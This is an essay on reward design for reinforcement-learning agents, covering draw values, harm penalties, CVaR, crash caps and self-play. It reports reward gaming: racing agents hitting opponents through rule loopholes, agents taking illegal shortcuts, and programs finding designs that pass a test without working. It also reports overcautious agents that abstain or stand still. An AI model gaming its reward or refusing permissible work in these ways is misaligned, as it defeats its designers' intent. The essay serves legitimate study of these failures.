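The one obvious safe outcome for a language model is to abstain, but a badly chosen reward for abstaining can make the model stop answering altogether. Agents that play games, drive, trade or carry out tasks can produce many more kinds of outcome, so their designers have more ways to reward safety and to get the reward wrong.

### Choosing the draw value

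The draw value, b, should equal the lowest chance of winning that the designer would accept in place of a guaranteed draw. Suppose a company has an agent that repairs server faults. The agent can fix a fault (a win), hand it to an engineer (the safe outcome) or make it worse (a loss). If the company would prefer a repair attempt to a guaranteed handover only when the attempt has at least a two-in-three chance of success, b is 2/3.

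Money gives the same number more directly. If a fix is worth $100, a handover is worth nothing and a botched repair costs $200, then

b = (handover − botched repair) / (fix − botched repair) = 200/300 ≈ 0.67.

The invented policies below show what happens if the designer guesses 0.5 instead.

| Policy | Fixed | Handed over | Botched | Reward at b = 0.5 | Reward at b = 0.67 | Value to the company |
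|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.725 | 0.80 | $40 |
| Bold | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.77 | $30 |

The break-even draw value is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57, so the guess is too low. The agent therefore learns the bold policy, which botches four times as many repairs and is worth $10 less per fault.

The loss from a wrong b is at most the error in b multiplied by the share of safe outcomes that the agent gives up. Here that limit is 0.17 × 0.35, or about 0.06 of the gap between a fix and a botched repair. A rough estimate of b is therefore usually good enough. Setting b to 0 can cause a much larger loss, especially if the agent could have finished most of its tasks safely.

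A designer can also take a finished reward and work out what trade-off it implies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for published self-driving rewards, treating a car that declines to move as the safe outcome. For each reward, it calculates how many kilometres a car must average per collision for driving to earn as much as staying put. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would earn at least as much by driving as by staying put.

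In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gets 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for each collision, and can keep driving after a collision. A car that collides once and still arrives earns 0.25, while a car that never moves earns 0. This reward still favours a collision-free route where there is one, but if the only way to the goal involves one collision, it favours colliding over staying still.

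One defence of such mild penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly and would stop driving if each crash were heavily penalised. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* responds that a penalty's effect depends on how well the current policy drives, so designers would generally need to raise the penalty as the driving improves.

### Penalising the worst results separately

A single draw value isn't enough when some losses are much worse than others. A racing car that finishes last has lost, but so has one that causes a pile-up. The designer can add a separate penalty, c, for serious harm:

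expected reward = P(win) + b × P(safe outcome) − c × P(serious harm).

The penalty should apply only to the worst results, just as a penalty in a contest reduces risk-taking most when it applies only to last place. The agent ignores a penalty that is too small and may stop competing if the penalty is too large.

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) encountered both problems in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to drive alone in Gran Turismo, a realistic PlayStation racing game, and rewarded it for progress along the track. Without a penalty for touching the walls, the agent ground along the barrier instead of braking for sharp bends. With a fixed penalty, it either ignored the walls or braked fully and stood still, depending on the penalty's size.

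The solution was to multiply the penalty for touching a wall by the square of the car's speed, so contact at 200 km/h is penalized 100 times as heavily as contact at 20 km/h. An agent that is still learning can drive slowly around the track without large penalties, but a fast agent loses too much reward if it uses the wall as a brake. On one track, the resulting agent set a faster lap than any of 52,303 human players.

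*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that raced against some of the world's best players. When it was rewarded only for progress, it learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned a high reward while avoiding the risk of a crash. The researchers therefore also rewarded it for gaining ground on nearby cars and penalized it for losing ground.

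The developers then had to discourage the agent from ramming its way past opponents. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agent responded to different penalties.

| Penalty for touching another car | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Very large, for any contact | Pulled off the road, waited for the others to pass, then drove alone |
| Only for contact that the agent caused, according to hand-written rules | Found ways to hit opponents that the rules didn't cover |
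| Small for any contact, with more for serious or clearly avoidable contact | Raced competitively, with a few infractions |

Under the third design, the small penalty applies to every contact, which closes the loopholes. The larger penalties punish bad driving without discouraging the agent from driving near other cars. For example, the penalty for running into the car in front grows with the square of the speed difference between the two cars.

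Wurman and colleagues report that on Sarthe, their fastest track, raising the penalty for any contact made the agent very timid. Removing parts of the collision penalty made it much more aggressive, and test drivers and race stewards judged those versions far too unsporting. With the mixed penalties, a team of four GT Sophy agents lost to four leading human players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021. After further changes to the training, the network and the rewards, the GT Sophy team won the October rematch 104 to 52.

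How timid a penalty makes an agent also depends on its skill. Suppose a successful overtaking move earns g, a collision costs c and the move ends in a collision with probability q. Trying it pays only if

q < g/(g + c).

If the penalty for a collision is nine times the reward for a pass, and every attempt ends in one or the other, overtaking is worthwhile only when the chance of a collision is below 10%. An agent that collides in 20% of its attempts should stop overtaking, while one that collides in 2% should keep trying. This fits Sony AI's experience with a penalty for any contact, which made early agents too cautious but no longer did once they could handle traffic better and trained against a better mix of opponents.

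The choice of training opponents mattered because it affected how dangerous overtaking seemed to the agent. Agents trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Those trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced against GT Sophy. A penalty that works well with one set of opponents may therefore work badly with another.

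Later agents kept the mixed penalties and added limits on contact. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that uses a camera view of the track. The agent loses a fixed amount of reward for contact with another car, plus an amount that grows with the square of the difference in the two cars' speeds. The researchers picked the version with the largest winning margin from those saved during training that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion had in his worst race.

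The agent Lee and colleagues picked matched or beat the champion on all three tracks, but on Sarthe it still spent more time in contact than he did. They attribute this to randomness at the crowded first corner. The limit was also loose, because an agent can do better than the champion's worst race every time and still hit more cars than he does on average.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the reward functions from a one-sentence description of fair racing. In the final evaluation, any agent that exceeded a limit on contact or on time off the track counted as finishing last. The limit on time off the track was necessary because some agents took illegal shortcuts. When a person gave feedback between rounds of reward writing, the final agents from all ten runs stayed within the limits, and three of them finished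 higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model gave the feedback instead, only three of ten stayed within the limits.

A penalty for contact also gives a near miss the same score as safe driving, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. With luck, a car that passes others with a centimetre to spare can earn full reward for a long time before it hits one. Penalising small gaps would give an earlier warning, but it would also discourage close racing.

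### Rewarding the margin, or only the order

In games with a score, a designer can reward both the win and its margin. The simplest way is to give the winner 1 + γm, where m is the winning margin and γ sets how much the margin matters, and to give the loser the negative of this.

A large γ can make the agent greedy. In the earlier Go example, where the program is ahead, the solid move wins 90% of the time with an average margin of 0.4 points, and the greedy one wins 40% with an average of 5.9. The solid move therefore earns 0.8 + 0.4γ on average and the greedy one earns −0.2 + 5.9γ, so the agent becomes greedy once γ exceeds about 0.18. This limit varies between positions, which makes it hard to find a value that is safe in all of them.

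A designer can cap the margin bonus to limit how many wins the agent will give up for larger margins. If a win earns between 1 and 1.1 depending on the margin, and anything else earns 0, the agent never gains by giving up more than one in eleven of its wins. Draws and losses still earn the same reward, so draws also need a value of their own.

Schmidt and colleagues avoid choosing γ by having the designer only rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, for example a fast win, a slow win, a draw, a slow loss and a fast loss. After each game, an agent's reward is the share of recent training games that ended worse for its side. If it did better than 80% of them, it gets 0.8.

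They tested this on a simple game in which two chess kings race to opposite ends of a small board. Agents trained only on wins, draws and losses were slow to give up time-wasting moves that let a perfect opponent draw. The agent trained on the ordering played randomly at first because it had no earlier games to compare with. It then learned to play optimally in about the same time as AlphaZero's method.

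Ranking a win above a draw doesn't specify how much better the win is. This method uses recent results to set the draw's reward. A side with W wins and L losses gets L/(L + W) for a draw. For example, if one side has won 70 of the last 100 decisive games, it gets 0.30 for a draw and its opponent gets 0.70. These are also the draw's values to each side on a scale where an average loss is 0 and an average win is 1.

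If the designer thinks a draw is worth half a win to both sides, the stronger side will gamble too much and the weaker side will play too safe. The draw values also shift during training as the results change. Schmidt and colleagues offer a variant with an extra bonus for winning, set by a number α, which again gives the designer a number to tune. In this example, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 raises the stronger side's draw value to 0.40, and lowering it to 0 raises the value to 0.50. At 0, however, the agent no longer gains anything by winning faster.

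### Changing what the agent maximises

The designs so far change the scores and leave the agent maximising their average. A designer can instead keep the scores and have the agent maximise a more risk-averse objective.

One option is to trade the average against the variance. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses between levers and tries to minimise

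variance − ρ × average reward.

When ρ is very large, this is ordinary reward maximisation. When ρ is 0, only the variance matters, so a lever that always loses is as good as one that always wins, because both have zero variance.

Measuring risk by variance also treats unusually good outcomes as risk. Suppose a trading agent can hold cash and earn nothing, or take a free position that gains 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns nothing. The position never does worse than cash, but its payoff has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so the agent refuses it whenever ρ is below 9.

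Learning itself can add variance. Sani and colleagues consider two levers with different fixed payoffs and set ρ, the weight on average payoff, to 0, so their algorithm compares the levers only by variance. Neither lever varies, so the algorithm rates them equally and pulls both equally often. If the payoffs are 0.2 and 0.8, its rewards have a variance of 0.09. Pulling only one lever would have given a variance of 0.

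Caution can also lower the average reward. In a windy grid world much like the one Jiang and colleagues used, Delétang and colleagues found that the risk-neutral agent earned the most on average, but the more cautious agents spent less time in the water.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst share of runs, such as the worst 10%. In the invented example below, a delivery drone can fly a low, direct route or a high one that strong winds often force it to abandon. The reward is 1 for a delivery, 0.4 for bringing the parcel back and −2 for a crash.

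| Route | Delivered | Returned | Crashed | Expected reward | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.82 | −0.8 |
| High | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.4 |

Expected reward favours the low route. CVaR favours the high one, because half of the low route's worst runs are crashes.

This works only because the reward distinguishes a crash from a returned parcel. If a delivery earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the worst 10% of runs average 0 on both routes. If CVaR covers the worst 20% instead, the low route scores 0.5 and the high route scores 0, so an objective meant to avoid risk picks the only route that crashes. The designer therefore has to score crashes and returned parcels differently before applying a risk measure.

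Training on CVaR is also difficult. An agent that learns only from its worst 10% of runs discards the other 90%, including its best ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a worse problem, which it calls "blindness to success". If an untrained drone crashes on 30% of its flights and every crash earns −2, the worst 10% of flights all earn the same reward, so the gradient is zero. The drone learns nothing, even if some of its successful flights contain the manoeuvre that would prevent the crashes.

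*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook this vanishing gradient because they assume rewards vary continuously. An agent whose games can end in only three ways is especially likely to encounter it. Grading crashes by severity would help, since some would then score better than others. Another remedy is to collect more data from dangerous situations, but this requires some control over the environment, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on a real street.

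A third option is to cap the probability of harm:

maximise expected reward, subject to P(crash) ≤ 2%.

A designer can set a cap on an agent's crash rate, which is often easier than choosing a penalty for crashing. A common way to train the agent under a cap is to subtract a penalty for each crash, raising the penalty while the crash rate is above the cap and lowering it while the rate is below. A cap also works alongside a win-only reward, because it limits crashes directly.

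The agent has little reason to be safer than the cap requires. With a 2% cap, the drone does best by flying low on 40% of its trips, which uses up the whole allowance. A simple cap also counts a scratched propeller and an injured bystander as one crash each. And if the drone can't yet fly without exceeding the cap, it can comply only by staying on the ground.

Rare harms are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a drone crashes on fewer than one flight in 1,000, its designer needs about 3,000 test flights without a crash. Simulated flights are cheaper, but they help only if drones crash about as often in the simulator as in the real world.

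### Running out the clock

In self-play, penalizing losses too heavily can leave both sides with no reason to compete. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a game that runs out of time scores 0. Two equal players each average −0.5 in a decisive game, so both do better if they let time run out.

In the Stanford student project *MiniHedgemony*, Wang and Soatto built a simplified version of a war game about allocating defence resources. Two sides with different roles move at the same time for 20 turns. Under the game's own scoring, agents improved steadily over about 50 generations, with later versions consistently beating earlier ones.

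The students then tried two changes to the reward. One penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the other penalised the agents for acting. Both made play more passive, and more games ran out of time. In some runs, each side learned to protect its score instead of trying to win. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewards hedging, so the extra penalties rewarded caution a second time.

This evidence is limited because agents trained on the altered rewards never improved steadily, so the project provides no comparison between a mature cautious style and a mature ordinary one. The results do suggest that designers should track how often games time out as well as how much reward the agents earn, because two passive agents can both score well.

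A designer can guide an agent without adding such an incentive by rewarding it for reaching a promising position and subtracting that reward if the position gets worse. When the added and subtracted amounts match exactly, the extra rewards don't change which policy is best for a single agent. Wang and Soatto warn that with several agents, these rewards can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

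### When one excellent result is enough

A reward designer may want a high-variance strategy when only the best result will be used and failures can be discarded with little loss. Suppose a program proposes designs for a battery material, and a quick, harmless test scores each one. One search method produces scores that average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, while another produces scores that average 50 with a standard deviation of 15.

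| Designs tested | Expected best score, steady method | Expected best score, varied method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 64 | 63 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 73 | 88 |

These figures assume that scores follow a normal distribution. With four or more tests, the varied method gives the better result, although its typical design is worse. If only a score above 80 is useful, giving all other scores the same reward matches what the designer wants.

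A designer can also train directly for the best results. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes a risk-seeking method from 2019 that updates the policy only on attempts whose rewards are in a chosen top fraction, such as the top 5%. This is the reverse of CVaR training, and it suits a search in which one success matters more than hundreds of failures.

The test also has to be reliable. Suppose one design in 1,000 works, and the test passes every working design but also 1% of the others. It will pass about eleven designs in every 1,000, and about ten of them won't work. The designer can still benefit if they can run a slower, more accurate test on those eleven. If the first test is the only one, training for high scores will also teach the program to find designs that pass without working.
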